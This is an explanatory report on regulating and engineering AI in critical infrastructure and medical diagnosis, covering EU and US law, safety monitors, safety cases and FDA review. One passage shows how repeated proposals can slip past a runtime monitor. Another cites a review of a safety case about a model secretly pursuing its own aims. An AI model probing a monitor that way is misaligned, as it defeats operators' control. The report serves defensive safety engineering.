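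Assessors should also consider whether a redundant or backup system would prevent the harm if the AI failed, which can narrow this list further. The Commission does not say how much weight this should have. For example, an AI tool that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance is not on the list, because the pipeline's safety systems work independently of it.

The operator must also be a "critical entity", which is an organisation that a member state has identified under a separate directive on resilience. If two neighbouring power stations ran identical software, it could be high-risk only at the one on the government's list. That list may be confidential, but the Commission says operators can ask for compliant software in their contracts without revealing why, and providers can choose to comply for all customers.

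AI that serves as a safety component in nuclear energy production also falls outside this use, although AI in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant could fall within it.

The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. Detecting abnormal operation is the first function on the list, and an anomaly detector that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk. But a detector that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is not, because it is only one precaution among several and a person decides what to do. The Commission also excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can only detect. The best explanation is probably that a detector counts as high-risk when operators depend on it for an urgent decision, rather than just for additional information. A provider could easily misclassify its product.

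### A security program that can stop a generator

The European Commission excludes AI used "solely for cybersecurity purposes". One excluded example is a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication network for suspicious patterns and alerts the security staff. This example, which also appears on the Commission's web page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, is close to the program at the gas-fired station.

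Suppose the station is on its government's list of critical entities, and the program's maker wants to keep the program out of the high-risk class. It has several arguments. The Act lets the provider define the intended purpose, and the maker's instructions describe a program for keeping intruders out. The Commission says that a component designed solely to prevent damage by third parties is not a safety component, and an intruder is a third party. Taking action doesn't automatically bring a program into the class either, since another excluded example is a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers and is meant to "neutralise" threats in real time. Finally, the turbine has its own conventional protection, which would trip it if an intruder made it spin too fast, so the maker could say that nobody's safety depends on the program.

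The opposing arguments start from how this program differs from the excluded one, which only sends alerts and runs independently of the systems that control the grid. The program at the station can reset a controller and so disconnect the generator, which looks much like the "safe stop" in the fifth function. The honeypot is a poor comparison because it can deal with an attacker inside the decoy without affecting a turbine.

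The word "solely" also weakens the maker's argument. An owner who only wanted to protect data would be unlikely to let software stop a generator. The obvious reason to allow it is to prevent an intruder from wrecking the machine or injuring someone, which is a safety purpose. The Commission also counts some protection against intruders as safety, since its high-risk examples include AI cameras and radar that guard the perimeter of an electricity site. On the maker's reading, software that detects a saboteur climbing the fence would be high-risk, but software that detects the same saboteur logging in and then stops the generator would not.

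The backup argument covers only one of the program's two possible errors. The turbine's protection may well prevent damage if the program misses an intruder, but it cannot keep the generator running if the program stops it by mistake. Other power stations might make up the loss, depending on the state of the grid at that moment.

Under the new paragraph 1b, AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. This appears to apply to both routes, and the paragraph contains no exception for cybersecurity. That exception comes from recital 55, part of the Act's introduction. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles. The program therefore seems to qualify, whatever its purpose, if a mistaken shutdown could injure a technician or cut power to people who need it.

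The maker could reply that paragraph 1b exists only to limit paragraph 1a, which deals with convenience and efficiency, and that the EU did not change recital 55 when it had the chance. The maker could also point out that the Commission excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances because it considers the link to any harm too indirect, even though it accepts that a fault in such a system could affect grid stability.

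The case for high-risk status seems stronger, at least when the maker advertises that the program can stop a generator. A version that only sends alerts is fairly clearly not high-risk, but the same product can often do both, depending on a setting. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A power station owner who buys an alarm and later lets it send commands could therefore become responsible for the risk management, testing and documentation of software that somebody else wrote. The original maker then has to share its technical documents and known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one, which makers of security software have a strong incentive to do.

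### The same program as part of a boiler

The European Commission takes a different view of cybersecurity in its draft chapter on regulated products, where it says that AI for cybersecurity can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. A footnote explains that the exclusion in recital 55 applies only to critical infrastructure. The chapter also counts false positives as failures if the danger is more than theoretical. False alarms are likely to heavily outnumber real ones on a plant's network, so the maker of a program that acts on its alarms would struggle to call a mistaken shutdown theoretical.

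Many gas-fired stations have large steam boilers, which are pressure equipment and belong to Section A. If the boiler's manufacturer supplied the security program as part of the boiler's controls, the program could be high-risk by the first route, even if no government had listed the station as critical. The same would be true if the program arrived later as an update or ran as a remote service. The Commission's examples include AI that predicts a dangerous rise in pressure and triggers a shutdown.

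A program that the owner buys separately to monitor the whole station's network is probably not part of the boiler. The legal status of the same software, equally able to stop the generator, could therefore depend on who sold it and how it was packaged. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds, and the Commission could reduce it by applying the footnote's reasoning to both chapters in the final guidelines.

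### Other EU laws that would apply

Even if the program falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class, other laws cover the station. NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive, applies to electricity producers above a certain size and to every critical entity. The owner must manage security risks, including those from its suppliers, and plan how to keep operating during an incident. Its directors must approve and oversee these measures. The owner must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. An incident under NIS2 need not involve an attacker or be irreversible, so the owner would probably have to report a mistaken shutdown that seriously disrupted supply, even where the AI Act does not require a report.

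The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the product instead of the plant. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and the Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027. Systems that detect and block intrusions are in one of its stricter categories, and their makers generally need an outside assessment. Products must minimise the harm they do to the availability of services from other devices or networks. This is about as close as EU law comes to a rule against mistaken shutdowns by security software, but the requirement is general, and an assessor might not consider turbine shutdowns. The Act covers only products supplied commercially, so a program that the owner wrote for its own use would be exempt. The AI Act has no such exemption. Under the amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the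 AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but it must still satisfy those on accuracy and robustness.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, could cover software for the turbine. Its definition of a safety component is narrower than the AI Act's, because the maker must have intended the component to perform a safety function and its failure must also endanger people. An independent body must assess machine-learning components with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, since the move to Section B, a manufacturer should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission must add matching requirements on risk management, logging, oversight and accuracy to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

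### The United States

In the United States, different agencies regulate different industries. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for car safety, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reactors. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and can enforce high-voltage grid standards written by an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). These agencies' rules and standards generally apply whether or not the equipment uses AI.

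This avoids the European argument over labels, because a plant owner can tell which law applies without first deciding whether its software is a safety component. But rules written for older equipment may not cover new kinds. One NERC standard requires owners to investigate when a protection system operates wrongly, and it counts an unnecessary trip as a wrong operation, which the SIL limits do not. However, the standard concerns relays and the equipment connected with them. If security software stopped a generator by resetting a controller, the relays might have worked correctly, and the owner might have nothing to investigate under that standard.

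States have begun to add their own laws. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, mainly limits government. The state may restrict the private use of computers for lawful purposes only where demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, such as public safety. One section covers critical infrastructure that AI wholly or partly controls. An earlier version of the bill would have required the deployer to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to consider the disruption a full shutdown could cause.

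Neither duty is in the final text. The deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system", and the policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI framework. This is much weaker than the EU's rules, which require the provider to finish its risk assessment and testing before anyone uses the system. But Montana's section depends on whether AI controls the facility, which is a simpler question than whether the AI is a safety component.

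### Who pays when someone is hurt

The AI Act allows authorities to fine companies but does not provide compensation for injured people. The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides for some of that compensation and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and a court must consider, among other things, an AI system's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update, or for failing to supply a security update needed for safety.

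Suppose that the program mistakes the contractor for an intruder and stops the generator, and the sudden change of load injures a technician beside the turbine. The technician could sue the program's maker, but would have to show that the program was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The mistake alone would not prove a defect, because the legal test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. The maker might argue that the program met its promised rate of one mistaken shutdown in ten years. The technician could reply that people are entitled to expect a program to check for maintenance work before it stops heavy machinery.

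Evidence is usually the hardest part of a case about AI, and the directive helps by letting a court order the maker to disclose what it knows. The court can also presume a defect if the maker refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Because of this last ground, the program's classification can affect what the technician has to prove. If the program is high-risk and its maker neglected the AI Act's rules on testing or robustness, the technician may not have to prove the defect. If the program is not high-risk, this ground applies only if the maker broke some other safety rule, perhaps in the Cyber Resilience Act.

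The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. It does not cover a factory's lost production in a blackout, or damage to the turbine, because the owner uses it only for business. The station's owner is usually not liable under the directive, because it does not count as the manufacturer unless it has substantially modified the program. Claims against the owner depend on each country's law on negligence and workplace injuries. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

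## How can a system be built so that an AI error does not become an injury?

Testing can rarely show that an AI model is reliable enough for dangerous work, so engineers usually assume it will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the system to cope. They add safeguards between the model and the people it could hurt, restrict which of its commands reach the machinery, and write down why they believe these measures are enough.

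### Layers of protection

Suppose an AI program controls the fuel supply to the boiler at the imaginary gas-fired station during start-up. In 1 start-up out of 10, it sets the fuel flow so high that the pressure would pass the safe limit. A protection layer cuts off the fuel when the pressure gets too high, but it fails once in 100 times. An accident happens only if both go wrong, so its probability is 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000 start-ups.

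Chemical engineers use this kind of multiplication in a method called layers of protection analysis. It is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the layer is no more likely to fail when the AI errs than at any other time. Without that assumption, the formula is

P(accident) = P(AI errs) × P(layer fails, given that the AI errs).

If the layer fails in 1 of every 20 start-ups in which the AI errs, the result is 1 in 200. At worst, every failure of the layer coincides with an AI error, and the result is 1 in 100, the same as if the AI asked for too much fuel every time.

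A shared sensor can easily make the AI and the protection layer fail together. Suppose both read the same pressure sensor, which sticks at a low value in 1 start-up out of 500. The AI adds fuel because the pressure looks low, and the protection layer does nothing for the same reason. Even if each still fails as often as before, the probability of an accident rises to about 1 in 360. A shared power supply can be just as bad if its loss stops the AI with the fuel valve open and leaves the protection layer unable to close it. Designers therefore often choose valves that spring shut when the power fails.

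A shared supplier is harder to notice, because the two layers may have separate wiring and still receive the same faulty update. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that a single update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. An operator can also be a shared cause of failure. Slides by Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) warn that independence is hard to demonstrate when the same person runs the process and acts as a safeguard.

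Engineers call these common-cause failures, and often estimate them with the beta-factor model. In this model a fraction β of a component's failures come from causes that also disable its twin. If two identical valves each fail with probability *p*, the probability that both fail is roughly

((1 − β)*p*)² + β*p*.

With *p* at 1 in 100 and no shared causes, both valves fail once in 10,000 demands. Both valves fail 6 times in 10,000 if β is 5 percent, and about 13 times if it is 12 percent. A third identical valve would hardly help, because in this model shared causes disable all three.

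Values of β seem to be higher than engineers had assumed. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values from 11 to 20 percent, depending on the type of equipment, compared with 5 to 7 percent in a 2013 industry handbook. For shutdown valves, they suggested 12 percent, up from 5. The rates varied a great deal between installations, so an average could still be far from the true value at a particular plant.

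The usual remedy is to make the layers different from one another. Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends physical separation, independent utilities, independent maintenance and testing, and diverse technology such as relief valves. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes the force of its spring, so it needs no sensor reading, electricity or software.

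### Why a second AI model may add little

An AI model that guards another may fail at the same time as the model it guards. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, tested how often different models make errors together. When they trained several kinds of model on the same housing data, every pair had positively correlated errors, and the correlation was strong between similar kinds. Correlations were more widespread among language models adapted to classify financial news than among image models. The researchers did not test safety systems, and they kept the training sets small, so the exact figures may not apply to a power station. But they traced the correlations to shared algorithms, shared data and shared foundation models (large general models that developers adapt for particular tasks), all of which are common in industry.

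*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 38 language models, where those that produced their outputs in the same way tended to make the same kinds of error. Running copies of one model is worse, because they all share the same flaws. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor instead. Low sun that blinds a camera, for example, is unlikely to affect a radar.

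A second model can still be useful, but the owner should first measure how often the two models fail on the same cases. A simple check that uses no AI is often easier to trust.

### Checking an action before it happens

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. It has three parts: a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a runtime monitor that selects which one has control. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to limit the AI's authority without having to verify the AI.

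At the boiler, the AI might propose raising the fuel flow to 80 percent. The monitor takes its own pressure reading and calculates how high the pressure could go if the flow rose to 80 percent and the fuel then had to be cut. If the answer is below the limit, the command goes to the valve. Otherwise the monitor discards it and closes the valve. A moment later the AI makes another proposal and the process repeats. As a rule:

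- if the proposal passes the check, execute the proposal;
- otherwise, execute the safe action.

The monitor must reject any action after which the fallback could no longer reach a safe state. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so a monitor that intervened only 10 metres from an obstacle would be too late. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the rule for switching to the fallback separately for each use.

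Limits can also be too tight. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024) warns that simple limits may constrain a model so much that it merely imitates the limiter, which would make using AI pointless. The document is an identical edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

### What the check guarantees

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this rule keeps a system safe whatever the AI proposes. In their design, the monitor draws up a set of permitted actions at each step, and the AI can execute only actions in that set. Let α*ₜ* be an upper limit on the probability that the set at step *t* contains a dangerous action, and η the remaining probability that the engineers' proof about the fallback doesn't hold. Over *T* steps,

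P(accident) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α*_T* + η.

If a start-up takes 1,000 steps, each α is one in a million and η is 1 in 10,000, the probability of an accident is at most 1.1 in 1,000. The formula does not depend on the AI, so the limit would be the same if the station's owner retrained the model every month or an attacker replaced it. This avoids much of the problem of test results becoming outdated with each new version, although the monitor still needs testing.

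The guarantee holds only if the AI has no other route to the valve and the monitor judges the whole set of permitted actions. If the monitor checks proposals one at a time, an AI that can keep trying will eventually find a mistake in the check. Suppose the check wrongly passes 5 percent of dangerous proposals and its errors are independent. If the AI submits ten dangerous proposals, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. After 50, it is about 92 percent. This can happen without malice, since many planning programs try again after a rejection.

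No monitor can make up for information that its sensors do not provide. Wan and colleagues proved a general limit, which is easiest to understand when two situations produce the same data but call for different actions. For example, a contractor and an intruder might leave identical login records. If a monitor permits a controller reset in no more than 1 percent of the contractor's visits, it can permit one in no more than 1 percent of the intruder's, because it cannot tell them apart. A more sophisticated model would not help, but a maintenance schedule might if it listed the contractor's visits.

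### Why a training penalty is weaker

Developers can also discourage dangerous actions during training by deducting points when a model chooses them. Suppose the boiler program earns one extra point by skipping a warm-up step, which causes excess pressure in 1 start-up out of 1,000. If the penalty for excess pressure is 500 points, skipping the step loses half a point on average but gains one, so the program still scores higher by skipping it.

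A penalty of 5,000 points would reverse this, but only if the program encounters it in training. In 1,000 simulated start-ups, there is a 37 percent chance that the excess pressure never occurs, in which case the program would not learn to avoid it. Even a well-chosen penalty only makes an action less likely, and it may not work in conditions missing from the training. A hard block works at the moment of action and doesn't depend on what the program has learned. Using both is still sensible, because a program that rarely proposes dangerous actions will rarely trigger the fallback.

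### When there is no safe fallback

The Simplex rule assumes that somebody knows a safe action. For the scan reader, a reasonable fallback is double reading by radiologists, which takes longer but is what the clinic would do without AI. TR 5469 mentions switching the power off as a possible fallback, which suits a metal press but not a ventilator.

At the gas-fired station, a monitor could refuse a command from the security program that would stop the generator, but the generator would then keep running, possibly with an intruder at the controls. If neither running nor stopping is known to be safe, η is large and the formula guarantees almost nothing. Before a better monitor could help, the engineers would have to create a safer state for it to switch to, such as manual operation with the network disconnected, and show that the station can run that way.

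### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check the model's inputs. A model usually produces an answer for any input, so one built to detect cancer in scans might give a cancer score to a picture of a knee. TR 5469 says it is typically impossible to verify a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data, and that classifiers often fail by giving wrong answers with high confidence. Checking each measurement against its normal range isn't enough, because every value may be normal even when the combination is new to the model.

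Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores how unusual an input is, and the system uses its fallback if the score passes a threshold. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses a common measure called FPR95, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

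Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have high error rates. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists average FPR95 values of about 32, 34 and 64 percent for three existing methods on a standard test with small photographs. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar when the detector correctly accepts 95 percent of familiar ones, though some researchers define it as the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. Under either definition, an error rate of about a third is a serious weakness in a safety device. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a test set of 3.1 million images, reports false-positive rates above 30 percent for most methods at a true-positive rate of 99 percent, even on images that should have been easy to tell apart.

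If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR95 of 32 percent on the first definition would catch 68 of them and miss 32. It would also reject 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so nearly nine out of ten switches to the fallback would be unnecessary. So many unnecessary switches would be tolerable if the fallback is review by a second radiologist, but not if it is a shutdown.

Published results can look much better when the test is easy. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99 percent accuracy in separating 50 brain scans from 50 other images, such as photographs. The test did not include brain CT scans or damaged MRI images, which a hospital is more likely to feed into the program by mistake. Even catching all 50 unfamiliar images would rule out only miss rates above 6 percent, by the 3/*p* rule.

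### The safety case

Someone still has to decide whether these measures together are enough. In many industries, the developer or operator presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It states a claim, provides evidence such as test results, and explains why the evidence supports the claim.

For the boiler program, the main claim might be that the pressure passes the safe limit in no more than 1 start-up out of 1,000. The argument is that this can happen only if the AI and the protection layer both fail, and that they fail independently. The owner could support it like this:

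| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The AI asks for too much fuel in at most 1 start-up out of 10 | It did so in 12 of 200 start-ups while running in an advisory role |
| The protection layer fails at most once in 100 demands | 300 realistic tests without a failure |
| The two fail independently | Drawings and an inspection, showing separate sensors, power supplies and suppliers |
| Cutting the fuel is safe at any point in the start-up | Calculations, and trial shutdowns at each stage |

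Suppose a technician points out that both pressure sensors connect to the boiler through the same narrow pipe. If the pipe gets blocked, both readings freeze. Every test result in the table is still correct, but the third row was wrong, so the main claim no longer follows. The owner could fit a second pipe or accept a weaker claim. The table makes it easier to see why the pipe matters.

The first row needs the most support because it is about a learned model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for this, developed at the University of York. The method provides reusable patterns of argument and a process for producing the evidence. Its six stages cover the model's role in the larger system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

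For the boiler program, the owner would start by turning the danger of excess pressure into a testable requirement, such as the limit of 1 start-up in 10. Next, the owner would show that the data include cold mornings, worn valves and different grades of fuel, explain the choices made in training, and test the model on data that its developers had not used. Finally, the owner would check that the model still works when connected to the real sensors and valves. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process should produce.

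Such thoroughness is not yet typical. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and concluded that safety cases for AI were still at an early stage of development. Many did not specify whether their evidence was independent or recent, a serious omission for a model that changes every few months.

### What the standards ask for

TR 5469 is guidance, so nobody can be certified against it. It sorts AI into levels by how the AI is used. At level A1 the AI can make decisions within a safety function, and at A2 it only supports that function, for example by diagnosing faults. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use during development. At level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it has no effect because the designers have isolated it. The boiler program would probably be at level C, since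 its mistakes determine how often the protection layer has to act. If it took over cutting off the fuel, it would move to A1.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards, while Class II needs extra methods, such as more testing or a monitor. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models usually belong to Class II or III. In the report's example table, AI at every level except D must also stop learning once it is in use.

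A successor that will set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in preparation. *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the German standards body DIN, lists the first part, on requirements, as a project that began in February 2025. The third part contains examples, and comments on its draft, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. The British standards body BSI says the series will cover, in general terms, how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

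For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) extends two older standards to AI: ISO 26262, on faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, on dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case should address. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the third and most recent edition added self-driving trucks. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so a company could meet them all and still have an unsafe vehicle.

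### Safety on paper

The main criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the loss of a British Nimrod, a military patrol plane, over Afghanistan in September 2006. It caught fire after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the plane's safety case had failed to identify the danger.

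Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the military outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the plane's original manufacturers, who spent four years on it. The crews and engineers who used the aircraft were not involved, and few knew the safety case existed. About 40 percent of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one. According to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general as self-fulfilling prophecies, since they argued that a platform was safe without examining what might make it unsafe.

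He still considered them invaluable when people used them properly. He proposed calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the operators help to write them. The operators' help would probably have made a difference with the Nimrod, where the mechanics knew about leaks. It may help less with AI, because the operators of a boiler program may not know any better than anyone else how the model will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

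Others have tried to make the search for flaws part of the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires a systematic search for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong, and suggests writing a countercase for the opposite conclusion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of excess pressure, from reasons to doubt the support for it, such as the shared pipe. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording how serious each doubt is and, if the team dismisses it, why. However, the team that writes the argument may still choose doubts that are easy to answer.

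Outside reviewers have less reason to do that. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people spent about four person-months looking for errors in Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They found substantive new concerns, including missing definitions and a central assumption with little evidence behind it. However, they had little contact with the company and could not see its internal documents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that an organisation that appoints an official dissident may come to treat criticism as just another step in the process.

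Peter Ladkin, whose work with Littlewood on software testing appears above, questioned whether the bias was as serious as critics claimed. In a message to The System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* (2014) discussion, he asked why the people who certify civil aircraft did not have the same bias. The question is fair, but aircraft certifiers also have detailed technical rules and long accident records, which developers of AI for power stations mostly lack.

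In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who helped to develop the field, accept that confirmation bias is a credible criticism of safety cases and say the evidence for their value is poor. They argue for asking whether safety cases work better than alternatives, such as detailed compulsory rules, for the same money. Comparing them directly would mean assuring the same system twice, and they doubt that any company's management would approve the expense.

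## How is AI for medical diagnosis tested, approved and watched?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most diagnostic AI before a company can sell it. The FDA authorises nearly all of this software because it resembles a product already on the market, which is weak evidence that it helps patients. Researchers have tested a few uses in large trials, especially breast screening, where the results are good. Hospitals and regulators know much less about how the software performs in everyday use.

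### How a device reaches American patients

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI-enabled devices are in Class II, for moderate risk, and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in purpose, technology and test performance to one already legally on sale. A company can therefore often get a new scan reader cleared by comparing it with an older one, without running a trial to show that either saves lives.

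A device with no such predecessor can go through "de novo" review if its risk is low or moderate. Once the FDA authorises it, other manufacturers can compare their own devices with it in 510(k) submissions. High-risk (Class III) devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to supply clinical evidence.

Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices as of September 2026. Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through de novo review and 21 through premarket approval. Of the total, 1,230 are for radiology. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching public documents for AI-related terms (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). It also doesn't show how many hospitals use each device.

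Some manufacturers consider even 510(k) too slow. In October 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to conditionally exempt several types of scan-reading software from it and to let manufacturers write their own plans for monitoring the software after sale. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company argued that the US could be 42,000 radiologists short by 2033, while AI helps with only about 1 percent of the country's diagnostic radiology. RSNA, a radiologists' professional society, opposed the exemption as inadequate and potentially harmful.

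In April 2026, the FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency had examined several years of cleared applications for one type of this software. It had put every one on hold at some point, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applications came from companies that already had a similar product on the market. A hold may only mean that the FDA wanted more data, but holds on every application make it hard to argue that the review is unnecessary.

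The petition had also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if the software got worse. The FDA replied that a doctor looking at a screening mammogram often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

### Updates approved in advance

The FDA's system is built around devices that stay much the same after review, which makes it a poor fit for a model that developers keep retraining. Since 2022 the law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make and how they will test each one. An update that follows the plan does not need a new application. For example, the maker of software that reads scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, and commit to releasing the new version only if it finds at least as many cancers as the old one in a fixed set of test scans.

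This partly solves the problem that test results apply only to the version tested, because the manufacturer has to test every new version against criteria that the FDA has already accepted. But if the test scans never change, the manufacturer may, after many rounds, end up choosing models that happen to do well on those particular scans. Few devices have such a plan so far. According to IntuitionLabs, 30 of the 295 AI devices in one count of 2025 clearances had one.

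### Software that escapes review

A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software, which advises doctors, from review. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so that software always needs review. To qualify, software must use other medical information, address its recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests an antibiotic, with its reasons, could qualify.

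In January 2026 the FDA began to read these conditions more loosely. It will now ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA kept many of its existing policies and that the change was not fundamental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that it is unusual for the agency to make more than minor changes without asking for public comment, as it did here.

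The exemption relies on the doctor to catch the software's mistakes. This seems riskier when the software gives only one answer, since the doctor has no alternatives to compare it with.

The FDA is also running a pilot, TEMPO, that exempts selected digital devices for chronic disease from premarket authorisation while their makers gather data on patients after release. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* lists the first participants, including a program that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication. When choosing devices, the FDA considers the risk to patients, the likely benefit and the company's plan for collecting data.

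### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, a manufacturer puts a CE mark on a medical device to declare that it meets EU law. Most devices don't need approval from a central regulator like the FDA. Software that informs diagnosis is usually in Class IIa or above, so a notified body, a private organisation designated by a national government, has to check it before the manufacturer can apply the mark. Some older software can stay on sale under previous rules until the end of 2028. The AI Act's duties for medical devices start in August 2028.

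Great Britain still accepts the CE mark for most devices. Since June 2025 its regulator, the MHRA, has required manufacturers to monitor their devices more closely after sale. The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada have agreed on principles for change control plans. Under these principles, a plan should be limited in scope and based on evidence, and the manufacturer should manage the risks for as long as the device is in use.

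### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for any diagnostic AI comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI program, developed with more than 200,000 scans, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

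*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports the screening results, and Gommers and colleagues followed the women for up to two years afterwards.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
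| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers and cut the number of scan readings by 44 percent. It called back slightly more women, but a larger share of them had cancer (30 percent, compared with 26 percent).

The trial's main purpose was to check that AI did not increase interval cancers, which are found between screenings. These matter because they include tumours that the radiologists missed. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 percent. Gommers and colleagues found a rate 12 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so AI narrowly passed. News reports such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*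 presented the 12 percent reduction as an established benefit, but it could easily be due to chance.

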